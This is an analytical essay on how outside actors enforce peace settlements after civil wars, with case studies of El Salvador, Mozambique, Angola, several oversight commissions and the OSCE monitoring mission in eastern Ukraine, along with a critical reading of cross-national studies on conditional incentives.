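ONUSAL had been checking the FMLN's weapons against inventories, a method that reveals little about weapons a party has left off the list. The monitors learned of the hidden weapons by accident, after explosions on 23 May 1993 under a car repair shop in Managua, Nicaragua, killed two people and exposed an FMLN arsenal. The Los Angeles Times' *Rebels’ Weapons Stash Jeopardizes Peace Process* (1993) lists 19 anti-aircraft missiles and more than 2,000 assault rifles, spread across five underground stores. These weapons belonged to the Popular Liberation Forces, the largest of the FMLN's five groups, but the other four turned out to have hidden weapons too.

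Salvador Sánchez Cerén, who led the group, wrote to Boutros-Ghali that "profound distrust" of the army had led it to keep the weapons as a last bargaining chip, to make sure the government carried out the whole agreement. This was an example of Walter's commitment problem, because the group had no foreign soldiers to protect it and kept weapons as its own guarantee. He also said that the group had meant to give the weapons up, but nobody could verify that intention.

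The FMLN stood to lose its legal status as a party, which it had gained the day before the December ceremony. According to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*, Cristiani threatened to revoke it. The government had good reason to want the penalty carried out, because a ban would have removed its main left-wing rival ten months before an election. The scandal also drew attention away from the unfinished purge of the army. American aid to the country was also at risk because it depended on both sides keeping the agreement.

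The Security Council condemned the violation but warned that suspending the FMLN as a party could badly damage the peace process. It held the FMLN to a promise to disclose all its remaining weapons and destroy them by 4 August. The FMLN led ONUSAL to about 120 more depots in El Salvador, Nicaragua and Honduras, and the destruction ended on 18 August, two weeks late. The FMLN kept its status as a party after ONUSAL gave the electoral tribunal the confirmation it had requested, and it chose its candidates on 5 September.

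An immediate ban would have taken away what the FMLN had disarmed to gain, and with it any reason to reveal the other depots. The UN's deadline let the FMLN keep its status by complying. The episode still did the movement considerable harm. Facundo Guardado, one of the Popular Liberation Forces' leaders, lost his chance to run for vice-president, and Serrano (1993), in *Repercussions of the Managua Arms Cache*, warned that the FMLN might already be on the way to losing the election. The arrangement also depended on certification by monitors who had been badly wrong eight months earlier. The head of the mission, Augusto Ramírez Ocampo, would say only that he was hopeful the list was complete this time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says Salvadoran Rebels Have Given Up Their Weapons*.

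Nearly 900 UN observers covered every polling centre in El Salvador's election on 20 March 1994. Their quick count, taken from 291 polling stations, came within half a percentage point of the official provisional result. ARENA won the presidency in a second round and took 39 of the 84 seats in the assembly, against 21 for the FMLN. The FMLN accepted defeat and stayed in politics. It won the presidency in 2009 and, with Sánchez Cerén as its candidate, in 2014.

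Outside pressure was much less effective at enforcing commitments without a clear deadline or a specific payment attached. By November 1993, the authorities had issued land titles to under 10 per cent of the people due to receive them. The government deprived the new police of equipment, withheld information from ONUSAL, and moved men from two abolished security forces into the old National Police, which Human Rights Watch called a "flagrant violation". Unknown gunmen killed several former guerrillas that autumn. The UN also reported that slow progress on land was discouraging donors from giving more to the land programme, so delays caused by others hurt the people still waiting for land.

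### Mozambique: paying Renamo to become a party

Mozambique's rebels were in a weaker position than El Salvador's. The Mozambican National Resistance (Renamo) had begun with Rhodesian support and then relied on South Africa, which was abandoning it by the early 1990s. It had thousands of fighters, but little money and few people who could run an office or a campaign. In October 1992 its leader, Afonso Dhlakama, signed a peace agreement in Rome with President Joaquim Chissano, whose party, Frelimo, had governed since independence.

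The UN sent about 6,000 troops and set up a trust fund to help Renamo become a political party. The fund eventually reached about $17 million, much of it from Italy, which had hosted the talks. It paid for expenses such as offices, housing and vehicles. Dhlakama also received around $300,000 a month in the year or so before the election, which allowed him to look after commanders who might otherwise have had little reason to follow him into politics.

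Aldo Ajello, the Italian diplomat who led the mission, could withhold money if Renamo stopped cooperating. Monthly instalments meant that he always had another payment to withhold, but they also gave Renamo a reason to cause trouble. In March 1993, while the fund was still being organised, Renamo withdrew its delegates from the commissions overseeing the peace and complained that they had no housing or transport. It returned when help was on the way. Renamo probably both needed the money to take part and had learned to use its participation to get money, though the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

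The UN was alarmed that Angola had held its September 1992 election while both armies were still largely intact. In Mozambique, it insisted that soldiers be demobilised before the vote, which delayed the election by a year to October 1994. Maekawa and colleagues also attribute the delay to the time needed to write an electoral law in a country with no history of competitive elections. Donors financed 18 months of payments to demobilised soldiers from both armies, on top of six months' pay from the government, so ordinary fighters had an income that would continue well after the vote.

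On the eve of the election, Dhlakama announced a boycott and alleged fraud. Ajello, donor governments and the presidents of neighbouring countries pressed him to return, promising to look into his complaints, and he gave in after a day. Chissano won 53 per cent of the vote to Dhlakama's 34. Renamo took 112 of the 250 seats in parliament, and Dhlakama accepted the result.

Little money was left in the trust fund by then, so the threat of losing it cannot explain why Renamo stayed. The fund's effect was indirect, because its money had given Renamo the means to win 112 seats, which brought salaries and public funding for the party. Most of Renamo's fighters had also gone home and were tired of war. Frelimo, meanwhile, gave Renamo no share in the government and appointed its own governors even in provinces where Renamo had won.

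### Renamo's return to arms

Matanock lists Mozambique among the agreements that held, which is fair for the first two decades. The UN mission left at the start of 1995 without having searched every suspected arms depot, and Dhlakama kept a few hundred armed guards at his old bases, ostensibly for his protection.

Elections continued, as her argument requires, but Renamo gained less and less from them. Dhlakama came within five points of winning the presidency in 1999 and said that Frelimo had stolen the election. In 2009 he won only 16 per cent of the vote, and Renamo was left with 51 seats. Foreign donors were paying for a large part of the state budget at the time, and some delayed their payments for several months after the 2009 election over the exclusion of a newer opposition party and other complaints about how Frelimo governed. The delay put pressure on the government, but by then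 donors had nothing comparable to withhold from Renamo.

In October 2012, Dhlakama moved back to the Gorongosa mountains with armed men and demanded new terms. Fighting began the following April, on a far smaller scale than in the civil war. In 2014 the government agreed to an amnesty and gave Renamo more places on the electoral commission. Dhlakama came down from the mountains and more than doubled his share of the vote, so he had gained from the violence. Clashes resumed in 2015 and lasted until a truce at the end of 2016.

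Dhlakama died in 2018, and his successor signed another peace agreement in August 2019. About 5,200 fighters then gave up their weapons, and the last Renamo base closed in June 2023, almost thirty years after a mission widely regarded as a success. Renamo had kept an armed force even after the trust fund turned it into a party, so the first round of demobilisation had settled little.

### Angola: two agreements, two wars

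Angola's government, led by the MPLA party, and the rebel movement UNITA signed their first agreement at Bicesse, Portugal, in May 1991. They were to merge their armies and then hold elections. A joint commission of the two sides monitored the agreement. The UN only verified the commission's work, with about 350 military observers in a country sixty times the size of El Salvador. Donors offered UNITA nothing comparable to Renamo's fund.

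When Angolans voted in September 1992, the new joint army was still mostly unformed. President José Eduardo dos Santos won 49.6 per cent and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, won 40 per cent, so a second round was required. Savimbi claimed fraud and pulled his generals out of the joint army, although the UN called the vote generally free and fair. At the end of October, fighting in the capital killed several of UNITA's senior politicians. The war resumed, and the second round was never held.

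The government and UNITA signed again in Lusaka in November 1994, and outsiders corrected many of their earlier mistakes. The UN sent about 7,000 people, most of them troops. Donors pledged around $1 billion for reconstruction, the mission had trust funds to spend, and outside governments threatened to withdraw aid. The agreement gave UNITA ministries and provincial posts as well as the parliamentary seats it had won in 1992, and its members joined a unity government in April 1997. But Savimbi stayed in the highlands with his best troops and sent many boys and civilians with old rifles to the demobilisation camps. The Security Council tightened its sanctions on UNITA in 1997 and banned its diamond exports in 1998. That December the government attacked UNITA's strongholds, and the country returned to full-scale war.

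### Size, diamonds and the price of losing

| Settlement | UN mission | Rebels' income | What the rebels kept after losing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, 1992 | A few hundred observers | Dwindling foreign support | Seats and town halls | No return to war |
| Mozambique, 1992 | About 6,000 troops | Very little | Seats | Small war from 2013 |
| Angola, 1991 | About 350 military observers | Some diamonds | Seats | War within weeks |
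| Angola, 1994 | About 7,000 people, mostly troops | Large diamond income | Seats, ministries and provincial posts | War by December 1998 |

A small mission succeeded in El Salvador and a large one in Mozambique, while Angola had one of each and both failed, so mission size does not separate the successes from the failures. Maekawa and colleagues find that more UN personnel generally go with better implementation, but they also ask why a small mission was enough in El Salvador. They distinguish voluntary defection, in which leaders deliberately break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which leaders cannot get others to carry it out. They classify El Salvador's defections as involuntary, which observers and technical help can manage, and argue that deliberate cheating calls for troops. That classification fits the electoral tribunal's missing paperwork and perhaps Cristiani's trouble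 with his generals, but not the FMLN's 120 depots, which were hidden deliberately.

Diamond revenue explains more of why threats to withhold aid had little effect on UNITA. The campaign group Global Witness estimated that UNITA earned $3.7 billion from diamonds between 1992 and 1998, or more than $500 million a year. Renamo's trust fund came to about $17 million. Donors were not going to match UNITA's diamond income, and most of the reconstruction aid would have gone to the government and the public, so Savimbi had little to lose if outsiders stopped it. The government was also hard to pressure because it had oil revenue. The diamond explanation is weaker for 1992, because UNITA took many of the richest diamond fields only after it had gone back to war.

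UNITA's later history suggests that its army and its leader, Jonas Savimbi, explain its return to war better than the stakes of the presidential election do. Those stakes were highest in Angola, where the winner would control the army and the oil money. But Mozambique's winner also took everything, and Dhlakama accepted the result. The Lusaka agreement failed even though it guaranteed UNITA a share of power regardless of the vote. Soldiers killed Savimbi in February 2002, and his commanders signed a ceasefire within six weeks. UNITA then disarmed, and it has lost every national election since without returning to war, although the Angolan presidency remains as powerful as ever.

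Angola is therefore an imperfect test of Matanock's argument. It held an election in 1992, but outsiders had few observers there and almost nothing to withhold. After 1994 they had troops and money, but the Lusaka agreement postponed the second round until the UN judged that conditions were right, and Angolans did not vote again until 2008. Donors who wanted to punish UNITA's delays therefore had no election to tie their threats to.

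## What comparisons across many peace settlements show

El Salvador's government needed outside money far more than UNITA did, but El Salvador and Angola also differed in size, natural wealth and how tired their fighters were. Three countries are too few to tell which difference mattered, so researchers have compared the aftermath of many civil wars. Almost all of this work concerns civil wars because governments rarely sign final peace agreements with each other. Fox and Jones (2025) count 85 final agreements in civil wars between 1990 and the start of 2024, and only seven between states. The results are therefore less informative about a treaty like the one between Egypt and Israel.

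### What happened after 118 conflicts

*How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?* (Matanock and Lichtenheld, 2022) reports the most direct test of conditional incentives. It covers 118 post-conflict periods between 1989 and 2012. The UN had a mission in 30 of them, and 16 of those missions used conditional incentives.

They collected the data on incentives themselves, counting political, economic or legal incentives only if these depended on compliance with the peace process and responded to what UN monitors reported. Without this rule, donors would look like enforcers even if they cut aid because their own budgets were short, or continued it whatever the parties did. The rule also means that the study tests monitoring and rewards together, the two factors multiplied in the worked example. It can be hard to apply, however. In El Salvador,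 the freeze over voter registration came before much of the UN's checking.

Matanock and Lichtenheld measured military coercion by whether a mission had the authority to use it. This slightly biases the comparison against military coercion, since permission to use force is weaker than an incentive that someone actually applied.

Conflict returned after 25 per cent of the periods with conditional incentives (4 of 16). It returned about as often after periods with a UN mission but no such incentives (71 per cent, or 10 of 14) as after periods with no mission (67 per cent, or 59 of 88).

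The same data are consistent with older studies, which found that UN missions help on average. Together, the 30 missions have a recurrence rate of 47 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for countries without a mission, but the whole difference comes from the 16 missions with incentives.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If incentives made no difference and outsiders had assigned them at random among the 30 missions, a gap at least this large in favour of incentives would occur about one time in 70. However, outsiders did not assign them at random, so this calculation does not show that incentives caused the gap.

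### Comparing like with like

In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), a study of 94 ceasefires between 1989 and 1999, Virginia Page Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is hardest to keep. Simply comparing failure rates with and without peacekeepers therefore makes missions look less effective than they are, because many of their settlements were likely to fail anyway.

Matching is one way to correct for this. Researchers list facts about each country that predate any mission, such as its income, the length of the war and the number of deaths. They pair each country that received a mission with a similar one that did not, drop countries with no close match, and compare outcomes. Harvard CARES's *A Matching Guide* teaches the method with a 2008 study by Gilligan and Sergenti, who found that UN missions helped peace last after a civil war had ended but had no effect on wars still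 under way.

According to Harvard CARES, once researchers have matched similar countries, only chance decides which of them got the mission. This holds only if the researchers match on everything that matters. Two countries can have the same income and number of war dead while their leaders differ greatly in their willingness to keep a promise.

Researchers often report such results as a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a settlement still at peace at the start of a year will collapse during it. If 10 in 100 such settlements collapse each year without incentives and 2 in 100 collapse with them, the hazard ratio is 0.2, or an 80 per cent lower risk. Unlike a simple count, this measure accounts for when each settlement failed and does not treat settlements still at peace when the data ended as permanent successes.

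After matching, Matanock and Lichtenheld still find a lower risk of renewed conflict where missions used conditional incentives, whether or not they could also use force. The risk is 80 per cent lower than with UN missions that lacked incentives. Their headline estimate is a 99 per cent reduction.

The 80 per cent figure is close to what the raw counts imply. If each group faced a constant risk over the same number of years, a fall in recurrence from 71 to 25 per cent would mean a reduction in risk of about 77 per cent. The same calculation gives about 74 per cent for countries without a mission.

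A reduction of 99 per cent is much harder to reconcile with four failures in 16. For both to be right, those 16 settlements would have had to be almost certain to collapse without the incentives. More likely, there are too few data for a reliable estimate. Matching discards cases, and when only a few failures remain in one group, a single one can change the ratio enormously. The 99 per cent figure is best read as a sign that the risk was lower, with the 80 per cent figure as a rough guide to how much.

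Neither figure accounts for differences that the researchers could not observe. The UN tends to go to hard cases, which may make missions look less effective than they are. The bias may run the other way for incentives, because donors can use aid to influence only parties that want it. A movement like UNITA, which had income from diamonds, is likely to end up in the group without incentives, however well incentives work elsewhere.

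A made-up example shows roughly how strong this bias would have to be to explain the whole gap. Suppose that incentives do nothing, and that conflict returns after 20 per cent of settlements when the leaders want peace and after 80 per cent when they do not. Suppose also that the leaders wanted peace in 15 of the 16 settlements with incentives, but in only two of the 14 without. The expected recurrence rates would then be 24 and 71 per cent, almost exactly the observed rates. Such a large difference in leaders' intentions between the two groups is hard to believe, so incentives probably explain part of the gap. A smaller difference could still explain a good part of it.

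Timing can also distort the comparison. Monitors need time to report a violation, and donors need time to respond. A settlement that collapses within weeks of an election, as Angola's did in 1992, may fail before donors can respond, so it tends to count as a settlement without incentives. Unless the analysis accounts for when each incentive began, early collapses will make incentives look more protective than they are.

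The data also stop in 2012, just before fighting resumed in Mozambique.

### Renewed war and broken promises

A government can keep the peace for years without handing over the land it promised. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame measure how fully the parties to comprehensive peace agreements carry out what they signed. These agreements are broad settlements meant to end a whole civil war. The researchers rate every provision from 0 (nothing done) to 3 (full implementation) in each of the first ten years. The implementation score is the total as a percentage of the highest possible total. Because all provisions count equally, a minor legal reform can add as much to the score as disbanding an army.

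Maekawa and colleagues applied these scores to 30 agreements signed since 1989. Their model predicts a score of 69.6 per cent with no UN personnel, and 71.0 per cent with a deployment larger than three-quarters of those in their data. This small difference is the gain from a single year, because the model already takes account of the previous year's score. Their coefficients imply that if the mission stayed, the gain would grow over time and approach seven percentage points.

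Other conditions mattered more. Where rebels had held no territory, a power-sharing agreement was associated with about six more points in a year. Each additional rebel group was associated with about two fewer points. UN political missions, which include observer and peacebuilding missions, made no detectable difference.

Madhav Joshi, SungYong Lee and Roger Mac Ginty found in 2017 that UN peacekeeping was associated with less implementation of peace agreements. Maekawa and colleagues found the opposite when they measured the size of each mission and controlled for conditions that make parties more likely to break their promises. These changes are reasonable, but the result deserves less confidence because its direction depends on the model.

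*International Third Parties and the Implementation of Comprehensive Peace Agreements* (Karreth, Quinn and colleagues, 2023) examines the role of money in carrying out peace agreements and covers the years 1989 to 2015. Parties carried out more of their agreements in countries that belonged to international organisations with high economic leverage, such as the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and regional development banks. They also carried out more in countries that had previously received more foreign aid. Karreth and colleagues argue that past aid makes future aid believable. This matters because, as in the worked example, only payments still to come can deter cheating.

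But belonging to the World Bank is different from receiving a loan that stops after a violation. These organisations might help simply by paying for reforms that a poor government could not afford, as the management view of compliance would predict. The association is therefore stronger evidence that outside money matters than that conditions on the money do. Karreth and colleagues trace how, after Ivory Coast's 2007 agreement, organisations and donors helped overcome resistance from people with a stake in the old arrangements.

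They also use instrumental variables to try to separate cause from correlation. This technique requires a factor that affects implementation only by changing how much outside influence a country receives. Gilligan and Sergenti rejected it for UN missions because they thought the results would depend more on the model's assumptions than on the data. Aid raises a similar concern, since few things affect how much aid a country receives without also affecting its politics in other ways.

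Outsiders also influence which agreements get signed, which complicates the study of what happens after signing. *Civil war mediation in the shadow of IGOs* (Karreth, Tir and colleagues, 2025) links membership in more of these organisations to a greater chance of a comprehensive agreement. Maekawa and colleagues warn that the UN's eagerness for a settlement can produce deals too ambitious for the parties to carry out. Such deals lower the implementation scores of countries where outsiders were active, while wars that never produced an agreement have no score.

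Joshi and Quinn find in *Implementing the Peace* that peace lasts longer when the parties carry out more of their agreement, including peace with groups that never signed it. Some of the influence probably runs the other way, because it is easier to reform courts and resettle refugees when there is no fighting.

Campbell and Di Salvatore (2023) explain in *Keeping or Building Peace?* why the outcomes can still diverge. Peacekeepers can reassure each side that the other is disarming, but reforms then depend on politicians who stand to lose power and resources from them, in a state that often cannot pay for them. For UN missions from 1997 to 2017, they measured how much of each mandate concerned peacebuilding, such as political dialogue and help with reforms, relative to security. They report that a greater focus on peacebuilding fosters "inclusive peace", meaning both less violence and wider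 participation in politics.

These studies generally agree that outside involvement helps, but they disagree about the role of soldiers. Matanock and Lichtenheld find that missions can prevent renewed war without authority to use force, whereas Maekawa and colleagues find that parties carry out more of a settlement when the UN sends more people. Both findings could be right, because Maekawa and colleagues count troops, police and observers together, and a larger mission can inspect more places and help with more paperwork as well as deter attacks. The studies also draw on many of the same wars of the 1990s, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

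### Four oversight bodies

Two missions with the same mandate and number of staff can perform very differently. In *After the Agreement*, a study for the United States Institute of Peace, Verjee (2020) compared four bodies that oversaw peace agreements, partly through interviews with people who had served on them or watched them closely. Verjee had been a senior official at the one in South Sudan.

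| Body | Powers on paper | Chair | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission for the Consolidation of Peace, Sierra Leone, 1999 | Supervise compliance and inspect any relevant site | A former rebel leader | War by 2000 |
| Aceh Monitoring Mission, Indonesia, 2005 | Investigate complaints and rule on them | Pieter Feith | Peace held |
| Assessment and Evaluation Commission, Sudan, 2005 | Monitor and evaluate, with no power to enforce | A Norwegian diplomat, then a British one | Agreement lasted its full six years |
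| Joint Monitoring and Evaluation Commission, South Sudan, 2015 | Oversee all transitional institutions and recommend corrections | A former president of Botswana, part-time | War in July 2016 |

A researcher coding these bodies from the texts of the agreements would rate Sudan's as the weakest, yet Sudan's agreement outlasted those of Sierra Leone and South Sudan. Sierra Leone's commission employed only a driver, an accountant and a messenger. Its chair, Johnny Paul Koroma, had led an armed group that had fallen out with its former allies, the main rebels. A former commissioner told Verjee that Koroma largely ignored his colleagues' conclusions and used the post to seek power.

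Sudan's commission could publish only what both parties accepted. In May 2008 the Sudanese army and allied militias attacked and looted Abyei, a town that north and south both claimed. The chair, Derek Plumbly, quickly took the commission there, including representatives of both sides, although its mandate did not provide for such a visit. The parties soon agreed to restore security. Plumbly worked full-time and had built relations with both parties, which probably helped. But the southern rebels also had a strong reason to keep the agreement, because it promised them a vote on independence in 2011.

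South Sudan's peace agreement, signed in August 2015, required its monitoring commission to be set up within 15 days, but the commission first met in late November. In December it let the parties depart from the agreed procedure for choosing ministers, and they learned that it would tolerate other departures too. The government, which had opposed the commission from the start, attacked its staff and its chair, Festus Mogae, who said he feared for his safety. Neighbouring states and the United States did too little to support him. The commission could already see the violations, but nobody penalised the government for them, so more inspectors would not have solved the problem.

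In Aceh, the parties asked for monitors to be present from the day they signed the agreement, and the full mission opened the following month. The monitors came from European and Southeast Asian countries, so a data set of UN missions would record Aceh as having no monitors. Aceh's success would then count as evidence against sending monitors, even though it had monitors who could rule on alleged violations.

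The mission's good result makes its faults easy to overlook. It checked the rebels' weapons against the number in the agreement, much as the UN had relied on the FMLN's inventories in El Salvador, and one commentator told Verjee that perhaps 16,000 more weapons remained. It also did little about human rights, though some scholars think this restraint kept the Indonesian government cooperative. Several Acehnese complained that the mission left in December 2006 with parts of the agreement undone, and some of the agreement's deadlines had still not been met more than a decade later. Aceh would therefore score better in a study of whether war resumed than in one of how fully the agreement was implemented.

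Hindsight may bias these accounts, since people are likely to remember a chair as weak if the agreement collapsed. Verjee chose four bodies that differed in membership and mandate, and four cases are too few to show how much a good chair helps. Verjee concludes that the parties' willingness to keep their promises matters most, and that a monitoring body's performance will rarely decide the outcome by itself.

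Some of the bodies' most useful work went beyond monitoring. In April 2000, Sierra Leone's commission brought former enemies together for a conference in Bo. One commissioner considered this the commission's greatest achievement, though war soon resumed. After South Sudan's agreement collapsed, staff from that country's commission ran the secretariat for new talks, which produced a revised agreement in September 2018.

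## Eastern Ukraine, 2014–2022: monitoring a ceasefire that was broken daily

As in South Sudan, monitors in eastern Ukraine saw violations that nobody punished, but on a much larger scale. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states include both Russia and Ukraine, recorded about 1.56 million ceasefire violations between 2016 and 2021. It had drones, cameras and hundreds of monitors. The European Union had also imposed sanctions on Russia and promised to lift them once the parties carried out their agreements.

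The war began in April 2014, weeks after Russia annexed Crimea, breaking its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Armed groups with Russian leaders and weapons seized towns in the Donbas, an industrial region on the Russian border, and declared "people's republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk. Ukraine's army was winning the territory back until Russian troops crossed the border that August and defeated it at Ilovaisk.

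### What the parties signed at Minsk

A protocol of 5 September 2014 called for an immediate ceasefire, to be verified by the OSCE. According to Kyiv Post's *Minsk protocol published in Ukraine's official newspaper*, the protocol also called for permanent OSCE monitoring of the Ukraine–Russia border. A memorandum from the Trilateral Contact Group of Ukraine, Russia and the OSCE (2014) added a buffer zone at least 30 kilometres wide and required foreign fighters to leave Ukraine.

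Heavy fighting resumed that winter. On 12 February 2015 the negotiators signed a second agreement, the Package of Measures, while the leaders of France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine met in Minsk. Both sides were to pull back their artillery to leave a gap of at least 50 kilometres, or 70 for rocket launchers and 140 for the longest-range systems. Ukraine was to give the region a special status and hold local elections there. It would regain full control of its border only after the elections and a constitutional reform.

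Ukraine therefore had to hold a vote in territory it did not control, next to an open border with Russia. Kyiv wanted the security steps first and Moscow wanted the political steps first, so each could blame the other for the delay.

Russia's ambassador signed the documents alongside two separatist leaders, but Russia presented itself as a mediator with no duties. The agreements required "foreign" forces to leave but did not name a country. *The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland, 2021) notes that the OSCE did not officially recognise Russia as one of the two sides either. The Package of Measures also set no penalty for a violation. Three days after the ceasefire began, Russian and separatist forces captured the railway junction of Debaltseve, where the separatists claimed the ceasefire did not apply.

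### Unarmed monitors

The OSCE had opened its Special Monitoring Mission in March 2014, before the fighting began, to report on security and human rights across Ukraine. Its mandate never changed, because any change needed the consent of all 57 OSCE states. The monitors were unarmed civilians who could not separate the armies or order a tank to leave. In 2019 the mission had about 1,300 staff, more than 740 of them monitors, and a yearly budget of around €100 million.

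Patrols did most of the daytime observing. At night, when most of the recorded shooting took place, the mission relied on cameras and on monitors listening from bases near the front. It had about 28 cameras by early 2020, as well as satellite images and long-range drones. In 2018, 53 per cent of its sightings of heavy weapons in forbidden areas came from patrols and 43 per cent from drones.

The mission published its findings every day, unlike the force in Sinai, which reports privately to Egypt and Israel. Daily publication gave outsiders reliable evidence, but it could also help the fighters. In January 2017 the mission's deputy head, Alexander Hug, said publicly that he had seen Ukrainian troops setting up new positions near a water filter station outside Donetsk. A Ukrainian news site suggested that his remarks had provoked an attack. Nobody proved this. The mission later helped arrange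 a local truce so that technicians could repair the station.

The mission often didn't report who had fired, because its task was to report facts, not carry out investigations. Sometimes the facts were enough to show where the fire had come from. After rockets killed about 30 people in the port of Mariupol in January 2015, monitors examined the craters and reported that the rockets had come from separatist-held areas. EU foreign ministers met within days, and the EU added names to its sanctions list in February. Few later incidents were as deadly or as easy to trace.

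The mission faced the most restrictions in the areas it most needed to reach. Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* reports that 96 per cent of the restrictions in 2020 were in areas outside government control. Fighters there also jammed and shot at the mission's drones. In April 2021, while Russia was massing troops near Ukraine, jamming stopped one of the mission's long-range drones from taking off, the first time this had happened since 2014.

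A separate OSCE team at the border watched only two Russian checkpoints. Its former chief, Paul Picard, said that observers saw people cross in camouflage without insignia, but could never see what happened between the checkpoints. Russia ended the mission in 2021 by refusing to renew it.

Russia also had citizens in the main mission, 39 of them in December 2020 according to the OSCE's *Status Report* (2020). Many Ukrainians suspected them of spying, and the mission dismissed one in 2015 after he said while drunk that he was a spy for Moscow. Härtel and colleagues think the Russians' presence nevertheless made the mission more acceptable to the separatists. If so, the mission had to accept some exposure to Russian intelligence to enter separatist territory.

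### What 1.56 million violations can show

The 2016 and 2017 figures below come from a briefing by Hug, reported in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *OSCE SMM*. The 2018 and 2019 figures come from the OSCE's *2018 Trends and observations* and *2019 Trends and observations*. The Kyiv Post and UATV (2022) reported the mission's totals for 2020 and 2021.

| Year | Ceasefire violations | Explosions from tanks, mortars, artillery and rocket launchers |
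|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 320,130 | – |
| 2017 | 401,336 | about 34,000 |
| 2018 | 312,554 | 8,470 |
| 2019 | 299,633 | 3,373 |
| 2020 | 134,767 | – |
| 2021 | almost 94,000 | 1,133 |

The 2017 estimate for explosions is a calculation from the OSCE's statement that they fell by 75 per cent the following year.

A "violation" in these totals can be anything from a burst of rifle fire to the explosion of an artillery shell. Just over half of those counted in the year after July 2020 were shots and bursts of gunfire, according to OstroV's *OSCE SMM records almost 49 thousand facts of violations in Donbas* (2021). The total can therefore stay level while the war becomes much less dangerous. In 2019 violations fell by only 4 per cent, while explosions from heavy weapons fell by about 60 per cent.

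Some of the recorded fire was not aimed at anyone. On one day in December 2021, the mission judged that 144 of 270 violations were training exercises (OSCE, 2021). The total could also rise because new cameras were installed, or fall because a blocked road kept monitors away, even if the amount of shooting stayed the same.

The OSCE says that restrictions on the mission, excluding those due to mines and unexploded shells, rose by about a third from 2017 to 2018. The reported totals of 2,422 in 2017 and 1,176 in 2018 are not directly comparable, because only the 2018 figure leaves out restrictions due to mines and unexploded shells.

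The mission's counts of violations also did not show why people fired. Valerie Sticher, who studies ceasefires, distinguishes four kinds of violation: those that leaders order for military advantage, retaliation, attempts by lower ranks to spoil a truce, and local quarrels. An outsider needs to know which of these occurred to decide whom to penalise.

Large changes in the violation count over a few days are more informative, because the number of cameras and patrols hardly changes in that time. The two sides repeatedly recommitted to the ceasefire. After five such recommitments in 2018, violations fell by 77 per cent on average, but after 15 days the count was higher than before. A recommitment in July 2019 held for 40 days.

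The truce of 27 July 2020 held much better, with average daily violations falling from 623 earlier in the year to 33 in the rest of it. The two sides had agreed to discipline their own soldiers for violations and to return fire only on orders from their leadership. The monitors had no new power to punish anyone, so the change in orders is the most likely explanation. The drop also suggests that commanders could have stopped most of the earlier shooting if they had wanted to. The improvement did not last, and Ukrinform's *OSCE* reports that daily violations in December 2021 were about five times as high as a year earlier.

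### The sanctions tied to Minsk

The EU imposed its main economic sanctions on Russia in July 2014, after a missile fired from separatist territory brought down a Malaysian airliner and killed 298 people. It cut large state banks off from long-term borrowing in Europe and banned arms sales and the export of some oil-drilling technology. That September, it extended the borrowing restrictions to some oil and arms companies. In March 2015, EU leaders tied the duration of these sanctions to the complete implementation of the Minsk agreements, which they expected by the end of the year.

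Extending the sanctions required a unanimous vote, normally every six months, so any member could have ended them by refusing. Several governments complained about lost trade, but none blocked an extension before the invasion of 2022, which made the threat to keep the sanctions in place believable.

The EU's condition for lifting sanctions was poorly suited to restraining fire along the front because partial compliance brought no relief. The sanctions on Russia stayed much the same whether the monitors recorded a thousand violations a day or 33. In 2016 Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, suggested lifting them in stages as the parties made progress, but the EU kept the all-or-nothing condition.

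Full implementation of the Minsk agreements also depended on Ukraine's parliament. When it gave preliminary approval to constitutional changes in August 2015, a grenade thrown during protests outside killed four national guardsmen, and the changes went no further. Russia could not have earned full sanctions relief by its own conduct alone, and Ukrainian delays kept the sanctions in place. Russian officials rejected tying sanctions relief to implementation, saying that only Ukraine and the separatists had obligations to carry out.

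Those who think the sanctions worked note that in the seven years after Debaltseve, the front moved very little and the separatists did not take Mariupol, which some of their leaders had said they wanted. Western governments had threatened harsher measures if Russia went further. The sanctions also hurt the Russian economy, though the damage is hard to isolate because the price of oil collapsed at about the same time. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2015 that the sanctions and Russia's ban on Western food would initially reduce Russian output by 1 to 1.5 per cent.

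But the big offensives stopped in February 2015, a month before the EU tied the sanctions to Minsk, so that condition cannot have stopped them. Ukraine's army was growing stronger, and the second agreement offered Russia possible leverage over Ukrainian politics without taking more territory. Russia also captured Debaltseve while the sanctions were in force, never returned control of the border, and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

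The fear of further sanctions may have made another large attack less attractive to Russia for a while. There is little sign that existing sanctions reduced the daily shooting or brought Russia closer to carrying out the agreement. The long period in which the front line barely moved is weak evidence even for deterrence, because nobody knows whether Russia planned an attack and then called it off.

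### How monitoring restrains fighters, and how it can backfire

Research on earlier wars suggests that monitoring should help. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Fortna found that peace between states lasted longer when their agreements provided for demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees or joint commissions to settle disputes. She argued that such measures deter attacks by giving the attacker more to lose, reassure each side about the other's intentions, and keep accidents from growing into battles. The monitors in Ukraine could do something about accidents, but they could do much less to deter attacks, and their accurate reports of daily shelling did little to reassure either side.

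Other scholars have suggested that monitors can give fighters a reason to break a ceasefire. An armed group may fire to show its opponent its resolve, knowing that the monitors will report it. It may create incidents in one place to draw patrols away from another, or to show mediators that it still matters. It may want to learn what the cameras can detect. It may also be testing whether anyone will punish violations, in which case it learns from each unpunished violation that the next one is safe.

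Nobody knows how common these possible mechanisms are. Reports from Ukraine and Sri Lanka suggest that some violations had such motives. A monitoring mission not backed by penalties seems most exposed to the last mechanism, because fighters can learn that outsiders will do nothing. A rise in recorded violations after monitors arrive would not prove the theory, since better detection would also increase the count.

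Härtel and colleagues judge that the mission did more good than harm up to 2019, and that its presence probably prevented atrocities and further escalation. They rely largely on assessments by journalists, officials and analysts, and have no similar stretch of front without monitors to compare with. Still, the mission helped repair crews reach damaged waterworks, which benefited civilians whether or not the war ended.

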